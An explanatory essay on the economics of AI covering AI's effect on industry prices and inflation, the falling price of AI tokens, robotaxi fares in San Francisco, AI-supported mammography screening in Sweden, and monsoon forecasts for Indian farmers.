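*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) compares industries over the same period. Prices tended to grow almost one percentage point more slowly in industries where productivity grew one point faster. Relative prices rose in industries with little productivity growth, as Baumol had predicted, and the real output of those industries fell relative to that of others.

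Measurement error could explain part of this pattern. A price index that misses improvements in a service, as Britain's old telecoms index did, overstates price growth and understates productivity growth. Such errors would link slow productivity growth with rising prices even if firms passed none of their savings on to customers. The problem is worst in services such as health care and education, where quality is hard to measure.

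Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that greater use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered the prices of the industries' products. To separate the effect of robots from other changes, they used differences in how well robots suit each industry's tasks. But most robots are used in factories, whose goods often compete with imports. Clinics and care homes face much less foreign competition.

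### A first test of AI and prices

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, looked for a similar effect from AI in America's national accounts. The two economists, who work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, split each industry's price growth into its sources:

Δln P = Σ w<sub>K</sub> Δln p<sub>K</sub> + Σ w<sub>L</sub> Δln p<sub>L</sub> + Σ w<sub>M</sub> Δln p<sub>M</sub> − Δln TFP

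For small changes, Δln is roughly the percentage growth. P is the industry's selling price, and the three sums cover capital (K), labour (L) and bought-in energy, materials and services (M). Each input's price growth is weighted by w, its share of the value of output. TFP is total factor productivity. For example, if labour's share is a half and wages rise by 4%, they push the selling price up by 2%. Productivity growth of 1.5% would limit the rise to 0.5%.

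The study covers 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023. Highfill and Samuels used Census surveys to rank 19 broad sectors by the share of companies using AI, as they explain in an earlier paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). They classed industries as AI-intensive if they belonged to the top quarter of sectors in 2022, which were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, company management, and education. They treated 2022 and 2023 as the years in which AI could have affected prices, and used a difference-in-differences method to compare the AI-intensive industries with the rest.

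Prices in AI-intensive industries grew 2.28 percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison predicted, with a standard error of 0.58 points. The table shows average annual growth and its sources, in percentage points. The last row shows the growth left over after the equation accounts for the other inputs. Rounding affects some totals.

| | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Other industries, to 2021 | Other industries, 2022–23 | Difference in the change |
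|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in selling price | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | −2.3 |
| From capital | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| From labour | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| From bought-in inputs | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| From productivity | −0.8 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose almost twice as fast as before. The result is negative only because price growth sped up much more in other industries. The comparison can't show whether AI lowered prices overall.

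### Other explanations for the result

Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI caused the difference, because too much else changed in those years. The economy was still recovering from the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up energy and food prices. Farming and mining were among the sectors that used AI least. Their selling prices follow world markets, so a surge in oil or grain prices would make price increases in AI-intensive industries look small by comparison.

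The other industries also depended more on physical inputs. Before 2022, energy and materials accounted for 28% of the value of their output, compared with 6% in the AI-intensive group. But higher materials prices directly explain only about 0.2 points of the difference, and energy prices explain almost none, perhaps because they fell back in 2023.

Wages are a more likely explanation for part of it. After the pandemic, American restaurants, hotels and warehouses had to raise pay to find staff. In industries that used less AI, workers without a degree added 0.5 points a year to price growth before 2022 and 1.2 points a year after that. In AI-intensive industries, which employ fewer such workers, they added 0.2 points in both periods. A shortage of low-paid workers could produce this pattern even if AI had no effect on prices.

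Productivity accounts for the largest part of the difference, and nearly half of that part is due to a fall in productivity in the other industries. Errors in price measurement could also contribute. Prices for education and professional advice are hard to measure consistently, and if statisticians underestimated how fast they rose, the accounts would show slower price growth and faster productivity growth.

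Highfill and Samuels repeated the test with the sectors that used AI most in 2018, which meant replacing education with finance and insurance. The price difference was similar, at 2.41 points, but input prices, chiefly wages, now accounted for about 1.5 points of it and productivity for only 0.9. The explanation for the price difference therefore depends on which sectors count as AI-intensive.

The effect also seems too large for the amount of AI in use. Only 5.2% of companies used AI in 2022, even though Highfill and Samuels counted those that had only tested it. A sector ranked in the top quarter if about 7% of its companies used AI. If AI users produced a fifth of an industry's output and did not affect other companies' prices, their prices would have had to rise over 11 percentage points a year more slowly to produce the result. Competition could spread the effect to other firms, but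 such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the small savings that executives reported several years later.

### Conflicting evidence from America and Europe

By contrast, another American study, by Abo-Zaid, found that after late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries more exposed to AI. He measured exposure by how much of an industry's work involves analysis, reasoning and handling information, whether or not its firms had adopted AI. He attributes the faster rise to the high initial cost of introducing AI, which comes partly from the computing and energy it needs. But many of these industries rely on highly educated staff, and anything else that raised their costs or demand after 2022 would produce the same pattern.

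The main European study is *Artificial intelligence and inflation in the EU* (2025), by Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski. It compared AI use and producer prices across manufacturing and service sectors in 24 EU countries. According to Swedroe's *AI and Inflation* (2026), the study found that inflation was on average 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The link was strongest in services and did not appear at low rates of adoption. It was statistically clearer in the euro area than across the EU as a whole.

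The economists conclude that AI is a structural force dampening inflation, which is a strong claim to make from figures on AI use for 2024 alone. Fewer than 5% of firms used AI in some eastern European service sectors, compared with over 40% in some advanced manufacturing sectors in the west and north. These sectors also differ in wage growth, energy use and foreign competition. Firms under pressure to keep prices down may also be quicker to adopt AI, in which case low inflation would be partly a cause of adoption.

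Firms' plans give little sign of price cuts. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. The 7% of firms that made significant use of AI expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than firms that did not use it. Lighter users' plans did not differ clearly from those of non-users. Heavy users did not expect lower wage or input costs, so most had no obvious saving to pass on. They may have planned to charge more for a better product, which could still benefit customers, but the survey can't distinguish that from higher profit margins.

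Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, found the opposite among Italian firms. Those using AI expected to raise their own prices less than those not using it. The two surveys may differ because the Italian result covers adopters in general, while the euro-area result covers only the small group of heavy users. Both surveys recorded firms' intentions, not the prices customers later paid.

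In *AI and the euro area economy*, Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, judges that AI's overall effect on euro-area inflation has so far been limited and uncertain. He expects the effect to depend heavily on how fast and how widely firms adopt AI. Highfill and Samuels call for data that would give a clearer answer for America: how much each industry spends on AI, and a price index that accounts for improvements in AI itself.

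## Does AI get cheaper as it is used more widely?

By most estimates, the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen by more than half each year, yet many customers' AI bills have risen. Driverless taxi prices have not fallen in the same way, and a ride in San Francisco still costs more than an Uber or a Lyft.

### Why scale can lower costs

Suppose a company spends $100 million on training an AI model, and each answer then costs 1 cent in computing. The average cost per answer is F/q + c, where F is the fixed cost of training, q is the number of answers and c is the computing cost of each one. The average is 11 cents for a billion answers, 2 cents for 10 billion and 1.1 cents for 100 billion. Beyond that point, more answers barely lower the average, and only cheaper computing can reduce it much further.

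Developers also have to pay the fixed cost again for each new model version. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that versions lose their earning power within months as better ones arrive, so a developer has little time to spread the cost of each. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) assume that about half of America's AI computing goes to training and research, and the rest to inference, which means running trained models to produce answers.

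Firms also learn to cut costs as they produce more. If every doubling of total output cuts unit cost by 20%, three doublings cut it by almost half. Equipment costs less per request when it is busy. If a chip costs $2 an hour to own and run, each request costs 0.2 cents when 1,000 arrive in an hour and 0.8 cents when only 250 do.

Korinek and McKelvey attribute the fall in AI's price to better chips and better algorithms. These would help a company with few customers too, so the fall doesn't prove that wider use has made AI cheaper. The link between scale and price is partly indirect, since large revenues pay for the research behind these improvements.

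### The price of a fixed level of capability

AI companies charge software developers by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. A token from a 2026 model may be far more useful than one from 2023, so Korinek and McKelvey hold capability constant. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. They give the price of the cheapest model in each performance tier every week.

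For each month, the two economists compare the tiers' prices with those of the month before and combine the changes into a Fisher index, which averages the results from old and new weights as in the earlier fruit example:

P = √[(Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁)]

Here p is a tier's price, q is the quantity sold, 0 marks the earlier month and 1 the later. Suppose the price of a million tokens falls from $1 to $0.80 in a basic tier and from $10 to $7 in an advanced one. Customers buy 100 million basic tokens in both months, but their purchases of advanced tokens rise from 10 million to 20 million. The fractions are 0.750 and 0.733, so the index is 0.742, which means prices fell by 26%.

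Multiplying the monthly results together, which economists call chaining, gives the change over a longer period. A new tier joins the index only in its second month, so launching an expensive model can't raise the index.

The chained index falls by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens of the same capability as it did a year earlier. But models' responses to test questions also become 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2), which means the price per answer falls by 94% a year.

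Korinek and McKelvey then use this price to estimate how much AI America produces. They work out how many hours AI chips ran, based on data centres' electricity use, and multiply the hours by the chips' rental rates. By this measure, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. With the price of inference falling 16-fold a year, this implies that inference output grew about 39-fold a year. The calculation assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same.

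The paper also proposes an "AI GDP", which treats AI computing as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. The island's GDP in 2025 was $251 billion at current prices and $31 trillion at 2023 prices, the latter about as much as the whole American economy produces in a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate a much smaller benefit to the American economy. Their upper bound, which assumes that all the measured quality gains passed directly into final goods and services, is a boost to real GDP of 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

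### Slower falls in newer data

Other researchers also find that the cost of AI is falling steeply, though they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score on difficult science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year.

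The most recent detailed study, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), points to a slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with models' scores on 64 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and used a hedonic regression to estimate how prices changed for the same level of capability. On this measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%.

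| What the measure follows | Annual fall |
|---|---|
| Cheapest token in each capability tier (Korinek and McKelvey) | 97% |
| The same, allowing for longer answers | 94% |
| Cost of completing a task by the cheapest route (Epoch AI) | about 92% |
| Cost of a given test score, best-value models (*The Price of Progress*) | 80–90% |
| Price at constant capability, weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | about 70% |
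| Price at constant capability, all models equal (Zhu) | about 40% |
| Average price that buyers paid (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 17% |
| Each existing model's own price (Zhu) | 7% |

The last row shows how a conventional price index could miss most of the decline. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they launch a better one at a similar price, so an index that tracks each model separately records almost no change. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

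The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though seven months is too short to show that the decline has ended. Some prices have dropped since. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. But the median price change was zero among 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August.

Part of the gap between 97% and 40% arises because Korinek and McKelvey follow only the cheapest model in each tier. But even the lowest prices for capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the threshold for "capable". The later period probably accounts for some of the difference. List prices may also be far from what AI costs to supply, since some sellers subsidise their models to win customers.

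Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in summer 2026, and it covered few of the models that offered the best value. The result therefore doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

### Why users' bills can rise

A firm's AI bill depends on the price per token, the number of tokens used per task and the number of tasks. Suppose a firm pays $10 per million tokens and has AI answer 1,000 customer emails a month, using 2,000 tokens on each. Its monthly bill is $20. A year later, an equally capable model costs 30 cents per million tokens and uses 4,400 tokens per email, so the same work costs $1.32 a month.

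The firm might instead buy the newest model, still at $10 per million tokens, and have it look up each customer's records, check the stock and draft a refund. If that takes 50,000 tokens an email, the bill is $500. The firm's bill has then risen 25-fold, even though the price of the old service has fallen by 93%.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a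 coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per person a month.

By September, the increase showed signs of weakening. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were starting to treat tokens as interchangeable, like salt or wheat, and that a measure of spending on language models had begun to fall. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the fall to a split between a few technology companies that could afford the best models and everyone else, who used everyday models.

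A customer whose bill rises isn't necessarily worse off. The firm in the example could have kept the old service for $1.32, so it presumably expects the new one to be worth the extra money. It may be wrong, or it may be buying the new service only because its rivals have.

### What a better benchmark score is worth

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. Their index is most informative for someone who needs a fixed level of capability, and that person can save no more than they used to spend. If a customer used to pay $1,000 for AI and needs no more than before, a 94% price fall saves them $940. Although $1,000 of spending now counts as 16 times as much output, the customer is not 16 times better off.

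The saving is also small when AI is a small part of a service's cost. The translation office in the earlier example paid $200 a week for its AI subscription. If that price fell by 94%, the office would save $1.88 on each of its 100 documents, which cost $40 apiece to produce. A better model would help more if it reduced the time translators spend checking, but a model that scores higher in mathematics or programming may not do that.

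Benchmark scores can also be inflated if the test questions were in a model's training data. Zhu found signs of this for newer models in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price fall from 40% a year to 29%, with a confidence interval that included no fall. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't measure.

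### Robotaxi fares in San Francisco

Robotaxis are a harder test of whether scale lowers prices, because every extra passenger needs time in a physical car. The fare-comparison app Obi has repeatedly tracked ride-hailing prices in San Francisco, where Google's sister company Waymo runs driverless cars.

According to CleanTechnica (2025), the first study collected nearly 90,000 price offers for the same routes and times between 25 March and 25 April 2025. The second analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the averages. The last column shows the further change by March and April 2026, from a release by Obi (2026).

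| Service | Average fare, spring 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Change | Further change by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −4% | +18% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% | +5% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% | +12% |
| Tesla | not yet operating | $8.17 | – | +41% |

Waymo's premium over Uber shrank from 31% to 13% between the two studies, and its premium over Lyft shrank from 41% to 27%, mostly because Uber and Lyft raised their prices. The gap with Uber narrowed by $2.63, of which $1.89 came from Uber's increase and 74 cents from Waymo's cut. The gap with Lyft narrowed by $1.77, of which $1.03 came from Lyft's increase.

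The comparison is rough because the second study covered a wider area and the holiday season. Waymo's premium also depends on the type of average used. In Obi's January release (2026), Waymo's median fare was 15% higher than Uber's and 33% higher than Lyft's.

Waymo's small price cut did not last. If the spring 2026 increases apply to the winter averages, its average fare rose to about $23, and its premium grew again, to roughly 27% over Uber and 34% over Lyft. The spring figures come from searches by the app's users, who may have wanted different trips from those in the winter study. Kwon (2026), reporting from San Francisco in August for the South Korean news site Newsway, still found robotaxis more expensive than ordinary ride-hailing.

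Regular customers may pay more or less than the listed fare. In June, Waymo introduced a $30 monthly membership. Miller (2026) judged that it offers little in return, in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*. Since September, passengers who combine a Waymo ride with public transport have been able to get $2.85 back (Dow, 2026, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back*).

Tesla's low fares are weak evidence of savings from automation, because the company was still paying safety drivers to ride in its San Francisco cars throughout these studies. Axios says Tesla was probably subsidising rides to attract customers, and the 41% increase in fares by spring is consistent with that.

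### What a driverless trip costs

Removing the driver replaces a wage with the cost of equipment. Om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) puts the cost of each of Waymo's Jaguar cars at about $175,000, including $100,000 for sensors and computers, and estimates that a car makes about 23 trips a day. If the car lasts five years, it costs about $4.20 per trip. With half as many trips a day, the cost per trip would double. Waymo's next model may cost about $75,000, which would reduce the cost per trip to $1.80 at 23 trips a day.

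Driverless taxis still need some human labour. According to a passage quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time in February 2026, one for every 43 vehicles. If an assistant cost $43 an hour, that would add only $1 an hour to the cost of running each car. But the company also has to pay for mapping, operations centres and setting up in each new city.

Carrying more passengers spreads those costs over more trips, provided the cars stay busy. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to manage robotaxi fleets, cites a November 2025 report that Waymo's cars spent almost half their time driving empty. Unlike a software company, Waymo must also keep buying equipment as it grows. Om.co calculates that going from 400,000 trips a week to a million would take at least 3,500 more cars, costing over $600 million.

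Lower costs would not necessarily bring lower fares. A company with too few cars for its customers has little reason to charge less, and Waymo's customers seem willing to pay extra. Obi reported that 70% of people in its 2025 survey who had tried Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft. Asplund argues in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* that Waymo's value to investors depends on its hardware costs falling faster than competition pushes down its prices. Passengers would gain most if prices fell faster than those costs.

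So far, the benefit to passengers has been clearer in waiting times than in fares. In spring 2025, Waymo had longer waits than Uber or Lyft. By the winter, its waits outside peak hours were often comparable to theirs, as Molla reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*. Average waits were about three to six minutes for the three services and nearly 16 minutes for Tesla.

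Fleet size explains much of the difference. If available cars are scattered at random over a city, the average distance to the nearest one halves when their number quadruples. Tesla had about 156 cars in the winter study and Waymo had about 1,000. If both companies had the same share of their cars available and served areas of the same size, Tesla's customers would on average be about two and a half times as far from the nearest car as Waymo's.

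### Higher costs for other people

AI's growth can also raise prices for people who don't use it, because data centres compete with them for electricity and equipment. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that electricity for AI computing in America cost $2.3 billion in 2023 and $11.9 billion in 2025. Even in 2025, electricity was only about 5% of the value of the computing. If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost about 5% more, so data centres have little reason to use less when power is scarce. Households and other businesses would have to make more of the cuts.

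A new data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a local grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover it. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand a year. If the existing lines can carry the extra load, everyone benefits from an economy of scale as the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the grid needs another $400 million a year for new lines and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents, and a household that uses 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $100 more. Making the data centre pay for the new lines would avoid that increase.

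The cost of AI can also reach people who buy phones and laptops, because those devices use memory chips that data centres need too. New chip factories take years to build. Until they open, higher demand from data centres mainly raises the price of memory, and laptop buyers pay part of the increase.

Software subscriptions make it harder to tell a price rise from an improvement. If a company adds an AI assistant to a $10 subscription and raises the price to $12, a customer who values the assistant at $5 gains $3, while one who never uses it loses $2. Zhu notes that America's consumer price index tracks software prices without hedonic adjustment. Such an index could record the whole $2 as inflation for both customers.

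The investment boom may also make mortgages and business loans more expensive, even for people whose work or services have gained nothing from AI. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to absorb a growing share of the economy's electricity, capital and skilled labour, which would probably push up the natural rate of interest, the rate at which an economy neither overheats nor slows.

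## Can AI make scarce specialists and resources go further?

Extra money can't quickly fix the shortage of trained staff in some services or the dependence of others on the weather, but AI may help people get more from what they have. In Sweden, it has nearly halved the number of readings radiologists must do to screen women for breast cancer. In India, it has helped forecasters tell millions of farmers when to expect the monsoon.

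### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second sometimes spots a cancer that the first missed. But many countries are short of breast radiologists, and most second readings find nothing because very few of the women screened have cancer.

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that most need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray, so neither she nor the person taking the image knew which one she was in.

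*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the method and gives interim results from 2023. An AI program gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas, which the radiologist sees only after studying the unmarked image. Radiologists alone decide whether to recall a woman for more tests.

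The interim analysis covered the first 80,000 women. About 7% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, and these included 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found in that group. Screening found cancer in one in 14 of these mammograms, compared with about one in 5,000 of those that scored 1 to 7. Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

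### What non-inferiority means

Reducing the number of readings does little good if radiologists then miss more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The table combines the final results with the interim workload figures and with case counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

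| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman (interim) | 1.16 | 2.08 |
| Women recalled for tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Cancers found at screening (final) | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (final) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (final) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (final) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (final) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, counting interval cancers in the total. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

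MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Because AI could save much work, the researchers were willing to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2 between the two groups. The actual ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.2, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test.

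The confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reports the 12% fall as a finding. The results may also depend on who reads the mammograms. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced readers.

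### The risk of overdiagnosis

Sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it doesn't prevent any interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening.

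Some of those cancers would probably have caused illness after the two-year follow-up, so finding them early could help. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. She then has the worry and treatment without any benefit.

The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In the interim analysis, screening found 60 of these in the AI group and 38 in the other group. This difference of 22 accounts for just over half of the extra cancers found in the AI group. Lång and colleagues suggest that the increase may be temporary, because a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers when a programme first uses it. Later screening rounds will show whether the increase lasts.

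The final results show higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. This is limited reassurance, because only 11 of the trial's 175 interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were not invasive. Finding more in situ cancers can therefore hardly change the measured sensitivity.

### What happens to the time saved

The trial counted readings rather than hours, but Lång and colleagues calculate that at 50 readings an hour, the interim saving would equal 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Patients benefit from the freed time only if the hospital uses it for something they need.

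*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated how much time AI could free in Norway if it replaced one of the two readers for every screening mammogram. Radiologists' annual reading work would fall from 6.5 full-time years to 3.3. But reading screening mammograms is only 9% of these radiologists' work, which also includes tasks such as examining women with symptoms, so halving the readings would free just 4.5% of their time.

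At an average Norwegian breast centre, the saving is about five hours of radiologists' time a week. A radiologist takes about an hour to assess a woman recalled after screening, so the centre could in principle see five more women a week. Its queue would shrink only if a shortage of radiologists' time was causing the delay. If the centre had no free examination room or nurse, the wait would stay the same. The radiologists might instead spend longer on difficult cases, which could improve care without shortening the queue.

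Extra recalls could use up the time AI saves. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and one hour for an assessment. If Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 full-time years, more than AI had saved. By the same arithmetic, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of just under 5%. In MASAI, the AI group had 44 more recalls, which would take 44 hours to assess at the Norwegian rate, far less than the roughly 615 hours saved on reading.

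*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of routine use, found that radiologists spent less time on mammograms that AI had marked as normal, but it did not directly assess how far their workload could fall. Gommers told ecancer that freeing radiologists for other work "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but neither the Swedish results nor the Norwegian estimate includes waiting times, so it is unknown whether patients have been seen sooner.

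### Does AI make screening cheaper?

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled the lifetime costs of screening 1,000 women every two years from age 40 to 74. They used prices from Linköping University Hospital, where two radiologists read only the mammograms that AI scores 8 to 10, about 30% of the total. This saves an average of 0.7 readings per mammogram. At €2.70 a reading, the saving is €1.89 per mammogram, but the AI licence costs €1.90.

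Over the women's lifetimes, radiologists do 11,810 fewer readings. That saves €20,703, slightly less than the €20,840 paid to the AI supplier. If only mammograms that score 10 get a second reader, as in MASAI, screening costs €5,394 less, or about 32 cents per mammogram.

The model still predicts an overall saving of €59,320, because earlier detection makes treatment cheaper. It also predicts a health gain of 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. But both results depend on the optimistic assumption that each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halves the number of interval cancers in the model. In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the true savings are probably much smaller.

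*Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, another modelling study, reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that AI would prevent 0.13 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women at a cost of $303,279 per QALY gained, which is more than health systems normally consider worth paying. In this model, AI also finds 21% more non-invasive cancers, which add to costs without improving anyone's health. The value of AI-supported screening therefore depends heavily on how many of the extra cancers it finds would have become dangerous.

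### Why farmers need to know when the rains will start

Farmers without irrigation must buy seed, hire workers and prepare land before they know what the season will be like. If they sow after the first showers and a dry spell follows, they may lose the crop, along with the seed and labour they put into it. If the continuous rains come late, the growing season is shorter, and they may be better off cultivating less land or taking other work.

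In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) used records from Indian districts between 1997 and 2022 to measure how a late monsoon affects crop yields. A delay of about a week and a half reduced rice yields by 1% to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6% to 4.3%, after adjusting for rainfall. A farmer who expects a late start might therefore plant less cotton.

A rain forecast can reduce the seed, labour and land that farmers waste, although it can't make the rain come sooner. Unlike a radiologist, who can read only one mammogram at a time, a forecast for a district can serve any number of farmers at once without becoming less useful to any of them. Sending it to one more farmer costs little more than a text message.

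Suppose a farmer can plant now or wait. Planting now earns $200 if the rain continues and loses $100 if a dry spell follows, which happens in three years out of ten. Waiting earns $100 either way. Without a forecast, planting now is the better choice, with an average profit of $110. A perfect forecast would let the farmer plant now in the seven good years and wait in the other three, which raises the average to $170.

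The whole gain comes from the three dry years, when the farmer is $200 better off. A study in any of the other seven would find no benefit. For this reason, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that one season's yields or profits can't show whether a forecast is valuable. They recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions. That is easier to measure, but it shows only that farmers found the forecast useful, not how much they gained. It also works only if farmers understood the message.

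### The Telangana experiment

Burlig and colleagues tested how farmers responded to a monsoon forecast in the southern Indian state of Telangana in 2022. They randomly chose 100 villages to be offered the forecast and 100 to be offered nothing. Farmers in another 50 villages could get insurance against a late monsoon. The forecast, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, was statistical and did not use AI. It predicted the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead and had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years.

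Before giving the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they thought the rains would come. The forecast was for an average start and proved correct. It was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. About two weeks later, farmers' expectations were 26% closer to the true date in the forecast villages than in the comparison villages.

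The third of farmers who had expected the latest start invested more after the good news, by 0.31 standard deviations on an index of land, cash crops and spending. Those who had expected the earliest start invested 0.08 standard deviations less, a change that could be due to chance. But the difference between the two groups' responses was very unlikely to be due to chance.

In an earlier version of the study, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), farmers who received bad news cultivated 22% less land. Those who received good news spent 34% more on seed, labour and other inputs, and were 16 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop.

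Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all the farmers with access to the forecast. The effect on farm profits is less clear, partly because floods in July hit many of the villages. Farmers who got good news produced more, but their profits were not clearly higher. Among farmers who escaped the floods, output and profits rose after good news and fell after bad news, in line with what they had invested. Farmers who got bad news were not necessarily worse off for earning less from their farms, since they had more time and money for other work.

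Accounts of the experiment sometimes make the gains sound larger or simpler than they were. EPIC India, part of the University of Chicago, carries a report that some farmers had net savings of up to $560 and that some cut costs by as much as a third when the forecast was favourable. The 2024 paper found instead that good news led farmers to spend about a third more. Farmers who had bad news invested less and had higher net savings, but mainly because they halved their debts, so the $560 figure does not mean that farmers earned that much more.

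### What AI added to the forecasts

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's start to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Conventional forecasting uses supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. AI weather models predict changes in the atmosphere from patterns in past weather, and they need far less computing power to run.

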